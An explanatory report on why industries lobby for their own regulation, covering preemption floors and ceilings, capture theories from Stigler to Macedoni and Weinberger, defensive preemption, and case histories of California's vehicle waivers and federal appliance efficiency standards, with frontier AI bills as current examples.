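# When industries lobby for their own regulation and what the resulting rules look like

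## What it means for an industry to ask for regulation

Firms usually lobby against new regulation, but several American industries have asked Congress for it. Chemical manufacturers worked with Congress on the 2016 law that overhauled the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal chemical safety law, and their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, now wants changes to it. Crypto companies spent years asking Washington for clear rules, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously* (2026), and in September 2026 the Senate declined to advance the bill they wanted. Self-driving car developers want a national framework for their vehicles, and Farrah (2026) made that request to the Senate commerce committee for their trade association in *Hit the Road, Mac*. Large technology platforms have called for a national consumer privacy law to replace differing state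 laws. The technology industry, including frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, is pushing for a single national AI standard, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes.

Rules that the regulated firms wanted might be weaker than the rules the public would otherwise have had. They might be the same in every state instead of varying, or they might last longer because nobody with money is trying to repeal them. Each of these descriptions compares the rules with an alternative, and people who disagree about requested regulation often have different alternatives in mind.

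In this report, requested regulation means a law or rule that a substantial part of the regulated industry publicly asked for, whatever the reason. The definition excludes motive because outsiders can check what an industry said publicly but can rarely check why. It requires only a substantial part of the industry because industries are seldom unanimous, and smaller firms may fear a rule that the largest firms want.

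### From bill to enforced rule

A federal rule usually begins with a statute, a law passed by Congress. Statutes tend to state broad goals and leave a regulator to write the binding details as an agency rule. A valid agency rule binds people and courts as firmly as a statute does. Congress delegates mainly because agencies have the technical expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). A more precise statute leaves the agency less room to set its own policy.

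While Congress is writing the statute, firms can testify, propose wording and offer or withhold their support, which matters a good deal when votes are short. They get more chances to influence the rules once the agency starts work. Dudley (2021) judges in *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process* that early informal contact may shape a rule more than anything firms do later, because the agency has not yet built a case for one approach. The Department of Transportation, for example, works closely with carmakers when it sets fuel economy and safety standards.

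The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews the costs and benefits of significant rules and checks them against the president's priorities. Its officials meet with outsiders on request, generally for half an hour, and mostly listen. Next the agency publishes the proposal and takes public comments, typically for 30 to 60 days. It must respond to the material points and base the final rule on that record. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Anyone may comment, but Dudley advises commenters that facts count for more than sentiment, and the regulated firms usually have the best facts on cost and design. Openings like these lead people to worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest.

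A firm that dislikes the final rule can sue, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which gives firms more reason to fight over the statute's exact wording. Congress can overturn a rule by a fast-track resolution, or leave it on the books and forbid the agency to spend money enforcing it. The agency or federal or state attorneys general may enforce the rule, as may injured people if the statute lets them sue (a private right of action).

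An industry can therefore support a statute before anyone knows exactly what it will require. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days after passage to write the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A company that backed the bill in July did so before much of what those plans must contain had been decided.

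### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Much of what industries ask Congress for concerns the states. Federal law can displace state or local law, which is called preemption. This power rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. Preemption can be express, meaning the federal text states it, or implied, meaning courts infer it from the law's structure and purpose.

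The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides implied preemption into field preemption and conflict preemption. Field preemption arises when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states. It displaces even state laws that agree with the federal one. Conflict preemption arises when a firm cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. The Supreme Court illustrated the first kind of conflict with avocados. If federal law forbade selling those with more than 7% oil and a state forbade selling those with less than 8%, no seller could comply with both.

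It is harder to predict when courts will find that state law obstructs a federal rule. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a state lawsuit over a car that lacked a driver's airbag. The federal statute's preemption clause did not cover such suits, but the Court found that the regulator had wanted carmakers to choose among a mix of restraints. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), another federal rule gave carmakers a choice of rear seatbelts, but the Court let the lawsuit proceed because preserving that choice was not a significant aim of the rule. A firm that wants protection from state law therefore has a reason to ask Congress for an express preemption clause rather than rely on the courts.

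Congress enacted about 439 significant preemption statutes between 1789 and the early 1990s, 233 of them since 1969, according to the U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Federal Statutory Preemption of State and Local Authority*.

Preemption clauses differ most in whether they set a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress limits a toxic solvent in household glue to 50 parts per million (ppm), when one state already has a limit of 20 ppm and another has a limit of 80 ppm. If the federal law is a floor, the limit of 80 drops to 50 and the limit of 20 stays. If it is a ceiling, the limit becomes 50 in both states, and the stricter state loses its rule. The terms refer to the level of protection, so a state goes above the floor by allowing less solvent. The Clean Water Act sets a floor. It overrides weaker state pollution standards and leaves stricter ones in place, as ChangeLab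 Solutions explains.

Federal ceilings were rare until the mid-2000s, according to Buzbee's *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), which calls them a "unitary federal choice." They shut out state regulators and state courts, where injured people bring out information that regulators may never see. Defenders of ceilings want this exclusion because it lets manufacturers plan around one settled rule. Buzbee worries that a single decision-maker will leave an outdated rule in place, with no state free to show that a better one works. Consumer advocates such as Public Citizen, in *Preserving State Consumer Laws*, argue that federal safety rules should usually be "the floor, not the ceiling."

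Intermediate designs include savings clauses, which protect listed kinds of state law from a ceiling, and sunset clauses, which Duke University (2022) defines as automatically repealing a section or a whole law.

### Three kinds of request

An industry that says it wants federal rules may want any of several things, and it helps to give them names.

In a duty request, firms ask for obligations on their whole industry, including themselves. They might do this to win customers' trust, or to burden competitors more than themselves. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) published a coalition letter supporting the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill on self-driving cars. The letter is partly a duty request because the coalition welcomes cybersecurity requirements. The coalition also wants federal vehicle standards rewritten for cars without a human driver, which is closer to asking for permission.

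In a regulator request, an industry asks for a particular agency to write and enforce its rules. Crypto companies have long wanted the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, rather than the Securities and Exchange Commission, to oversee most token trading. The bill that failed in September would have given their sector its first federal framework, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Agencies write most of the detail, so two bills with identical duties can produce quite different rules under different regulators.

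In a preemption request, an industry asks Congress to override state law and put little in its place. The clearest recent example is the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. A request meant to stop or replace stricter state laws is defensive preemption. Its supporters usually complain of a patchwork, meaning state laws that differ on the same product or conduct. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but that total does not show how many of them conflict.

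Most requests mix all of this together, and a bill's text may not show which part the industry cares about. A more useful test is to remove the preemption and see who still supports the bill. Congress may soon run that test on frontier AI. The July version of the FRONTIER Act barred states from adding certain duties, but in November Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast lists whether CCIA would accept a federal floor among the open questions.

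### Compared with what

Whether a rule counts as weak or strong depends on the baseline, which could be earlier federal law, the strictest state law, the typical state law, or the bill as it stood without industry support. Suppose, in the glue example, that the old federal limit was 200 ppm. One state had a limit of 20, thirty had a limit of 80, and nineteen had none of their own, so the federal limit applied there. An early version of the new bill set the limit at 30, and the industry opposed it. Congress then passed a version with a limit of 50, which the industry endorsed.

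| Baseline | Limit (ppm) | The new 50 ppm ceiling is |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier federal law | 200 | stronger |
| Typical state | 80 | stronger |
| Bill without industry support | 30 | weaker |
| Strictest state | 20 | weaker |

A trade association can truthfully say that the law cut the permitted solvent by three quarters, and a critic can equally say that it allows two and a half times as much as the strictest state did. The limit tightened in 49 states and loosened in one. If that state holds an eighth of the population, seven people in eight gained protection on paper. But if manufacturers had been selling glue nationwide that met that state's 20 ppm limit, to avoid making two versions, the law might in practice raise the amount of solvent in the glue everyone buys.

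The bill without industry support is the hardest baseline to use, because that bill might never have passed. Take a resident of one of the 80 ppm states, and let *p* be the chance that the 30 ppm bill would have become law. The expected limit from holding out for that bill is 30*p* + 80(1 − *p*), which equals the compromise limit of 50 when *p* is 0.6. The compromise was therefore better for that resident if the tougher bill had less than a 60% chance of passing, and worse if it had more. This treats every extra part per million as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Nobody observes *p*, so much of the argument over requested laws is about what Congress would have done otherwise.

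### Stringency, uniformity and durability

Stringency is how much a rule requires and how firmly it is enforced. It depends on whom the rule covers, what they must do, the penalty for violations and who can bring a case. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it requires continuous outside assessment only for those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Breaking the transparency, reporting or assessment duties can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in can seek that penalty. Defying a federal emergency order to suspend or restrict a dangerous model can cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no private right of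 action. A single grade for stringency will often mislead, because a strict duty that nobody enforces may change behavior less than a mild one that thousands of people can sue over.

Uniformity is the degree to which a firm faces the same binding requirements for the same conduct in every state. Readers can judge it from a bill's preemption clause and the exceptions to that clause. The July bill would have barred new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, making the rules uniform on that one subject. It would not have affected general laws, state rules on how people use AI, laws protecting minors or the states' own purchasing rules. Uniformity does not measure the quality of the rules, since states with no law on a subject are also uniform.

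Durability is how long a rule survives without repeal, rewriting or a lapse in enforcement. Court rulings, later statutes, spending bans and sunset clauses can all end that period. The 2016 chemicals law is still in force, but three bills to change it are now before Congress, according to the American Chemistry Council. An amendment may strengthen a law or severely weaken it, so the date of the first rewrite is of little use without knowing what changed.

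The duties and the preemption in a single law can also start and end at different times, so each needs to be checked separately. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that tech firms praised a June 2026 House draft on AI and consumer advocates criticized it. According to ArcaMax, the draft would have ended its preemption after three years. The July bill had no such limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July bill's preemption would begin at once, while the market for outside safety assessors would take years to set up. If Congress later bars an agency from spending money on enforcement but leaves the preemption clause in place, states still cannot regulate the field even though no one is enforcing the federal rules. As early as the late 1980s, state officials surveyed by the U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations agreed almost unanimously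 that every preemption statute should have a sunset provision.

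## The view that firms obtain the rules they want

One explanation for why firms ask for regulation is that the rules make them money, and politicians supply the rules in return for support. Historians such as Gabriel Kolko had made similar arguments about particular industries, and George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) made them into a general theory. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, held that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture," although people now treat Stigler's theory and capture as almost the same thing.

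### Stigler's argument

Stigler starts from the government's legal power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use that power in four ways. It can ask for a cash subsidy, or for barriers that keep new competitors out. It can ask the state to discourage substitutes and promote products that people use alongside its own. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. And it can ask the government to fix prices, so that firms cannot undercut one another.

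Stigler thought most industries would rather have control over entry than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. His example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. The refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to split it with anyone who opened a new refinery. Regulators at the time were good at keeping newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since 1938.

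Voters put up with this because each of them loses too little to make opposing it worthwhile. The US population was then about 200 million, so the oil quota cost each person roughly $25 a year. To oppose it, a voter would have to find out that the quota existed, work out what it did to prices, learn where the candidates stood, and then let this one issue outweigh all the others on the ballot, which is too much trouble to save $25. The oil companies had billions at stake, so they had good reason to hire lobbyists, fund campaigns and organize their employees. A politician who turns down ten industries gains ten determined opponents and very few grateful supporters. Economists usually call this "concentrated gains and diffuse costs."

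Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. If organized interests set the limits, they should be looser where many farmers owned trucks, and where railroads ran mostly long hauls on which trucks could barely compete. Both predictions held, and states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began licensing eleven occupations such as barbers and nurses, supported the theory less well. More than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and Stigler admitted that the results were not robust.

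The truck study is decent evidence that organized interests fare better in politics, but weaker evidence about industries seeking their own regulation, because the railroads wanted the limits that truckers had to obey.

Stigler also thought the political process would stop an industry from getting everything it wanted. Hearings and reviews take time and money. Outsiders can influence decisions, as when small towns keep an unprofitable rail line open. Small firms also have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Anyone who argues that big firms use regulation to crush small ones has to explain these quotas.

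### Peltzman's amendment

Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence for it. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, addressed one of these weaknesses. In Stigler's account, regulation works like an auction in which the highest bidder wins the right to tax everyone else. Peltzman instead modeled a regulator who wants as much political support as possible and can get it from both the industry and its customers.

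Call support *M*. It rises with the industry's profits π and falls as the price *p* that consumers pay goes up, while profits themselves depend on the price. The regulator does best at the price where

(support gained per extra dollar of profit) × (extra profit per $1 on the price) = (support lost per $1 on the price).

As long as consumers' anger has any influence on the regulator, the right-hand side is positive, so the extra profit from a $1 price increase must be positive too. A higher price would still make the industry more money, so the regulator sets a price below the one a monopolist would choose.

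A regulator who gives any weight to consumers will set the price below the one a monopolist would choose. Suppose a product costs $20 to make and buyers take 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. A monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. Cutting the price to $55 reduces the profit to $1,575, so the industry loses only $25 and every buyer saves $5. The next $5 cut costs the industry $75, and the one after that $125. A politician can therefore please consumers with the first cut while doing little harm to the industry, but each later cut does more harm for the same saving per buyer.

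On Peltzman's view, firms that ask for regulation benefit, but less than they could have from a private cartel that held together. Some firms may even lose while most of the industry gains. Peltzman also expected regulation to lean towards producers in depressions and towards consumers in booms. He expected regulators to prefer industries that start out either very competitive or close to monopoly, because these leave the most room for a price change that benefits regulators politically. Trucking and taxis fit the competitive case, and railroads and utilities fit the near-monopoly case. Peltzman conceded that his theory does not explain why governments were slow to regulate so many competitive retail and manufacturing markets.

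The amendment makes the theory more believable but also harder to refute, because the theory now predicts laws that give a little to everybody. Stigler's original claim has held up less well. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Peltzman has since offered a less absolute version of the claim, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

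### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler and Peltzman mostly treated an industry as one bidder. But firms in an industry compete with each other, and a rule can help one of them by hurting the rest. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman worked out when this is profitable.

Salop and Scheffman compared raising a competitor's costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to ruin a competitor. The predator loses money immediately, and loses it faster than its victim if it sells more, in the hope of earning it back later. Raising the competitor's costs avoids most of these problems. The competitor cuts output at once and the price goes up, even if the competitor never closes, so the dominant firm doesn't need large reserves to cover losses. Some of these moves are also hard to reverse, which makes the threat more credible. Salop and Scheffman list many ways to raise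 a competitor's costs, including exclusive deals with suppliers, advertising races and government regulation. They note that a mandatory product standard may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

The strategy is profitable if the price the dominant firm can charge at its current output rises by more than its average cost. Suppose a standard adds $4 to small firms' cost per unit and $1 to the dominant firm's. For each $1 increase in price, small firms would supply 30 more units and buyers would take 10 fewer. The price then rises by 30/(30 + 10) of the $4, which is $3, and the dominant firm gains $2 a unit. If buyers would take 150 fewer units instead of 10, the price rises by only 67 cents and the dominant firm loses about 33 cents a unit. The strategy therefore works best for products that people keep buying when the price goes up.

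Salop and Scheffman add that a cost increase that falls equally on all firms can sometimes raise the whole industry's profits, if something keeps new firms out and buyers have few alternatives. That could explain why an entire industry would support a request for a duty.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, suggests how firms can get rules that bankrupt their competitors without telling Congress that this is their aim. The title refers to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Independent Institute explains that Baptists supported these laws because they thought alcohol was evil, while bootleggers gained from them because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups never had to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass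 the law, which the bootleggers had a financial interest in keeping.

Yandle thought industry and labor want protection from competition, new technology, and losses that threaten profits and jobs. He observed that a carefully written regulation can provide that protection while citizens believe its only goal is to serve the public. He later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

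The theory cannot show whether a rule that firms requested is good without some independent measure of what the rule does. We cannot tell from the bootleggers' profits whether the Baptists were right about alcohol, and a safety standard that enriches the largest manufacturer may still be a good one.

### Why a large firm might want an expensive rule

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over how companies make and market cigarettes. Philip Morris, whose Marlboro brand led the market, was its most vocal supporter. Smaller rivals such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it most strongly, and critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act." Public health groups also supported it, providing the moral backing that Baptists provide in the "bootleggers and Baptists" account of regulation.

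The economists Macedoni and Weinberger attribute the split to compliance costs. Every company had to meet the same testing, reporting and advertising rules, and those costs do not grow in proportion to sales. In their illustration, lawyers to handle the advertising rules cost about $500,000, which can bankrupt a company with $2 million in revenue but is negligible for one with $200 billion. The advertising limits may also have helped Philip Morris directly, because they do less harm to a well-known brand.

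A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule drives out competitors. In an invented industry, one large firm earns $60 million a year and ten small firms earn $2 million each. A new rule costs every firm $3 million a year. The small firms would each lose $1 million a year, so they close. If the large firm captures half of the $20 million a year they used to earn, its yearly profit rises to $67 million after the $3 million cost.

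If the rule instead costs 10 cents per unit, the large firm still pays $3 million, but each small firm pays only $100,000 and stays open.

| | Before | $3m per firm | 10 cents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms in business | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Profit of each small firm | $2m | none | $1.9m |
| Profit of the large firm | $60m | $67m | $57m |

The large firm should lobby for the fixed cost and against the per-unit cost, even though it would pay the same under either. Anything over 15% of the abandoned profit would cover the $3 million, so the firm doesn't need to capture half. But the small firms might merge, share a compliance consultant or raise their prices, and then fewer of them would leave.

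Macedoni and Weinberger (2026), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, put this into a standard model with many firms that differ in size and productivity. An increase in fixed costs pushes out the least productive firms, and their customers move to the survivors. The government cares about consumers, the harm the product does, and firms' profits, with a bias towards either large or small firms.

In the model in Macedoni and Weinberger's 2024 working paper, a rule that costs every firm the same to comply with raises profits for firms with above-average sales and lowers them for the rest. The average firm's sales are κ/(κ − σ + 1) times those of the smallest surviving firm, where σ measures how readily customers switch between products and κ is higher when firms are more alike. With κ = 4 and σ = 4, a firm gains if it sells more than four times as much as the smallest survivor.

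If a rule instead raises the cost of each unit, prices in the model rise enough to leave every firm's profit unchanged, so no firm has a reason to ask for it. The two economists expect firms of all sizes to resist such a rule in practice, and they give a cigarette tax as an example.

Peltzman made a similar point about actual laws, as Conversable Economist reports. Large drug companies can handle the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective much better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their administrative costs led many smaller banks to exit.

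### The evidence from lobbying reports

The model predicts that larger firms will be more likely to support strict rules. This is hard to check because American firms must disclose what they lobbied on but not which side they took. Searching the disclosures for words like "support" can easily misclassify a firm's position. One report recorded support for a resolution that disapproved of an Environmental Protection Agency finding on greenhouse gases, so the firm was opposing regulation.

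Macedoni and Weinberger classified a sample of reports by hand, trained a machine learning algorithm on it, and applied the algorithm to the rest. This gave them over 20,000 classified reports, and the algorithm was 86 to 87% accurate. They then matched the reports to the firms' financial data. Among firms with the same amount of capital, those at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter regulation than those at the 25th. The pattern was the same when firm size was measured by employment or market share. The relationship was stronger in concentrated industries, such as beverages and tobacco, and in those where compliance is mostly a fixed cost, such as pharmaceuticals.

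Even among firms of similar size, those with expensive plants, heavy debts and equipment that is hard to repurpose tended to oppose regulation. A chemical company with billions invested in specialized equipment may have to rebuild it to comply, while a technology firm whose main asset is intellectual property can adapt more cheaply.

Macedoni and Weinberger controlled for three other reasons large firms might support rules: to shape them by lobbying in their favor (measured by lobbying expenditure), to advertise their quality through strict standards (research spending), and to gain a good reputation (environmental and social ratings). Each measure was sometimes associated with more support for regulation, but the effect of firm size remained about as strong with any of them included.

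I would not rely heavily on the exact figure of 12, although both versions found an effect in the same direction. About one classification in seven is wrong, though the two economists checked by hand and found no systematic bias. Most lobbying reports reveal no position, so the result describes only the firms that made theirs clear. The 2024 version took its financial data from a database of publicly traded companies, which mostly leaves out the tiny firms that a fixed cost would put out of business. It also found a much weaker effect. Its algorithm labeled about 97% of the classified reports as supporting regulation, and a doubling of sales went with an increase in support of well under one percentage point.

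### Wanting a rule and getting it

Lobbying reports record what firms asked for, but the view that firms obtain the rules they want is also about what they get. Macedoni and Weinberger assume in their model that the government gives weight to firms' profits, so the model is not evidence that real governments do.

Their best reply comes from data on whole industries. Where regulation increased, more businesses closed, and small firms accounted for all of the extra closures. Heavily regulated industries also tended to become more concentrated. The two economists do not claim this proves that regulation caused the closures. We would expect the same pattern whether large firms were getting their way or Congress had passed the rules over everybody's objections, because a fixed cost hurts small firms more. The economists also cite earlier studies, including one on energy policy, in which lobbying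 gave firms some influence over policy.

*Industry Size and Regulation*, by Law and McLaughlin, challenges this view more directly by comparing the number of regulatory restrictions across industries and US states. If industries with large firms or high concentration regularly obtained strict rules, they should have more restrictions. Law and McLaughlin found no statistically significant link between the number of restrictions and either average firm size or the share of employment in the largest firms, but the total size of the industry did predict the number. They suggest that the fixed cost of setting up a regulatory regime is easier to justify for a large industry, or that large industries attract more political attention.

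Defenders of the view have two reasonable replies. First, a count of restrictions gives a trivial paperwork duty the same weight as a $3 million testing requirement, and the theory is about the expensive rules. Second, Macedoni and Weinberger studied federal lobbying and which side each firm takes, and large firms can favor strict rules without winning them. Small firms lobby too, and Stigler had already noted that politics gives them more than their market share. But the second reply supports the claim that large firms want strict rules while weakening the claim that they get them.

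Exemptions for small firms would better test whether large firms support regulation to raise their rivals' costs. A rule that exempts small firms cannot drive them out, so a large firm with that aim should oppose the exemption. If it does not, it probably has some other motive. For example, a company that supports the outside assessments in the July version of the FRONTIER Act is willingly accepting a cost that its smaller competitors avoid.

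Even a correctly classified report doesn't show what the firm expected to happen without the rule. Philip Morris could have supported the 2009 law because it would burden Lorillard, or because Philip Morris expected something worse without the law. The largest firms are usually also the biggest targets for lawsuits, bad publicity and state legislation, so they may have the most to fear if there is no federal law. Larger firms would then be more likely to support regulation even if no firm ever gained from a competitor's exit. None of the three alternative explanations that Macedoni and Weinberger tested covers this possibility.

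## The view that state laws push firms into accepting stronger federal ones

Firms that expect something worse without a federal law have a reason to support one, even if it costs them money and leaves their competitors unharmed. In the best-developed version of this idea, the worse alternative is a set of state laws. Vogel (2022), in *The Politics of preemption*, found the same sequence in vehicle emissions, appliance efficiency, chemical safety and the labeling of genetically modified food. A few states regulate first, over the objections of business. Once firms face several differing state rules, they start to support a larger federal role. They accept stricter federal standards so that Congress will stop individual states from going further.

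Elliott, Ackerman and Millian (1985) argued that carmakers and the soft coal industry were partly responsible for the first significant federal air pollution laws. Both industries wanted uniform federal standards once the states threatened them with inconsistent and increasingly strict ones. This contradicted the belief that such laws simply come from a well-intentioned Congress. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and form of federal regulation*, named the idea "defensive preemption theory" and combined it with an older explanation of why other groups go to Congress. Environmentalists and state officials may want a federal minimum because they fear that states will cut their standards to attract industry, or because pollution drifts in from other states. If state laws push industry to ask for a federal maximum while environmentalists still want a minimum, both sides want a federal statute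 at once, which DeShazo and Freeman call the "regulatory sweet spot."

Environmental law scholars mostly accept that state laws push firms into accepting stronger federal ones. Buzbee (2009), in *State Greenhouse Gas Regulation, Federal Climate Change Legislation, and the Preemption Sword*, describes a broad consensus that state and local rules have led once-vocal opponents to prefer federal legislation, but doubts that the resulting federal law will be strict enough.

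### The range of ceilings a firm will support

Suppose a company sells water heaters in every state, and each percentage point of energy saving across all its heaters costs it $1 million a year. The company spends nothing with no regulation, and $10 million a year under an old federal rule that requires a 10% saving.

States with a quarter of the company's sales then require a 40% saving, and states with another quarter require 20%. The average heater now has to save 20%, which costs $20 million. The company also has to design, test and stock three versions instead of one, at $4 million for each extra version, which brings the total to $28 million. Building every heater to the 40% standard would cost $40 million.

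A federal ceiling lets the company go back to one version, so a ceiling of 24% would cost it $24 million. The company gains from any ceiling below 28%. It would much rather have 10%, but if Congress offers nothing better, it will support 24%, even though that is more than twice as strict as the old federal rule.

| | Cost to the company per year | Average saving per heater |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | $0 | 0% |
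| Old federal rule only | $10m | 10% |
| Patchwork | $28m | 20% |
| Federal ceiling of 15% | $15m | 15% |
| Federal ceiling of 24% | $24m | 24% |
| Federal floor of 24% | $32m | 28% |

The company supports both ceilings in the table, but the 24% ceiling saves more energy than the patchwork of state laws did and the 15% ceiling saves less. So we can't tell from the company's support whether a federal law will save more energy than the state laws it replaces. The company and the public can both gain from a ceiling between 20% and 28% only because separate versions cost money. If they were free, the company would oppose any ceiling that raised the national average.

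A federal floor of 24% leaves the requirement unchanged in the 40% states and raises it everywhere else. The company still has to make two versions, and it pays $4 million more than it did under the patchwork. No floor above the old 10% would save it anything here, so it has no reason to ask for one. Vogel describes the resulting conflict, in which firms want Congress to preempt the states and the states want to keep the right to be stricter.

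### Vehicle emissions

Los Angeles had severe smog after the Second World War, as the city spread rapidly across a basin that traps dirty air. The Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act of 1965 let the federal government set emission standards for new vehicles but did not stop states from setting their own. California's first tailpipe standards took effect in 1966 and aimed to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by as much as 80%.

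Carmakers pressed Congress to head off 50 different vehicle standards, according to Legal Planet's *Emmett Institute Publishes Issue Brief on California's Clean Air Act* (2019). The Air Quality Act of 1967 gave them most of what they wanted by barring states from setting standards for new vehicles. California objected that its smog was unusually bad and that air pollution was mainly the states' responsibility. Congress therefore allowed a waiver for any state that had adopted vehicle emission limits before March 30, 1966, and only California had. *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution*, an early law review article, called the preemption provision misguided because it severely restricted states' power to deal with an urgent problem.

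Congress let California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal ones if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. Other states may adopt California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. Dwyer (1997), in *The Role of State Law in an Era of Federal Preemption*, reported that a few northeastern states had adopted California's standards.

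Because of California's waiver, carmakers still faced the threat of state regulation after preemption. California later set standards that they could meet only with new technology, such as the catalytic converter. *Shifting Gears* (Carlson, Hankins and Stein, 2019) calls the waiver "one of the most successful examples of federalism ever enacted," because California experiments and the federal government follows.

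Limits on greenhouse gases from cars are the clearest example. The EPA under President George W. Bush denied California a waiver to set them, the first time it had refused a California request outright. The denial also blocked about a dozen states that wanted to use the same standards. According to Klass (2010), in *State Standards for Nationwide Products Revisited*, the EPA granted the waiver in 2009, soon after President Obama had announced national standards virtually identical to California's, under an agreement that included the car industry. The final rules required an average of 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. This is very close to what Vogel's account predicts, although the stricter federal standard came from an agency and not from Congress.

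California has received over one hundred Clean Air Act waivers in five decades, according to *Shelby County to Clean Air Act* (2024), a law review note on a 2022 lawsuit. In that suit, seventeen states argued that letting only California set its own standards violates the equality of the states. Nobody challenged the arrangement for several decades, and the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* dates the heavier debate to the late 2000s. The first Trump administration proposed revoking the greenhouse gas waiver in 2018. The EPA granted new waivers in January 2025, just before the second Trump administration took office.

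Later that year Congress rescinded California's authority to end sales of new gas-powered cars from 2035. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from the state's rules. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, a fast-track procedure for overturning agency rules that requires a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes most bills need. California has sued over the repeal, and the case is pending.

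In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, covering cars, trucks and lawn-and-garden equipment, including one granted in 2009. California sued again, arguing that the Act applies to regulations and that a waiver is not one. On September 2 a federal judge, Beryl Howell, blocked the move and told the EPA to restore the earlier position (Shepardson 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The administration appealed on September 15 (Shepardson, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). On November 4 senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn Howell's ruling. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to repeal the four waivers by this route (Shepardson, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). California therefore still held those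 four in November 2026, but not the one for 2035.

The 2025 repeal only partly fits the defensive account. Carmakers wanted relief from state rules, but they did not accept a stricter federal standard in exchange. The EPA and Congress were making it easier to sell gas-powered cars in the same period. The water heater company would behave the same way, since it prefers a 10% ceiling to a 24% one. Firms accept stricter federal rules in exchange for preemption only when they cannot get it with a smaller concession. The Senate's 60-vote threshold normally makes them bargain with senators who want strong regulation, but the Congressional Review Act let carmakers avoid this in 2025.

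### Appliance efficiency

States, most notably California, began regulating the energy efficiency of appliances before the federal government did. After the oil embargo of the 1970s, Congress passed an energy law in 1975 that relied on testing, labels and voluntary targets. Its supporters expected better-informed shoppers to make mandatory standards unnecessary. The law allowed a stricter state standard if the state could show a substantial local need and did not interfere with interstate commerce.

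In 1978 Congress told the Department of Energy to set mandatory efficiency standards for 13 household appliances, at the highest level that was technologically feasible and economically justified. The department at first concluded that no standard was economically justified. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and a federal appeals court overturned that conclusion in 1985.

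By then, manufacturers faced differing state standards and a federal department that could no longer easily decline to act. Their trade associations negotiated a compromise with the council, and Congress enacted it as the National Appliance Energy Conservation Act of 1987. The Act set federal efficiency standards for the covered appliances and barred states from regulating the energy efficiency of any product with a federal standard. It was stronger than earlier federal law, which had produced no mandatory standards.

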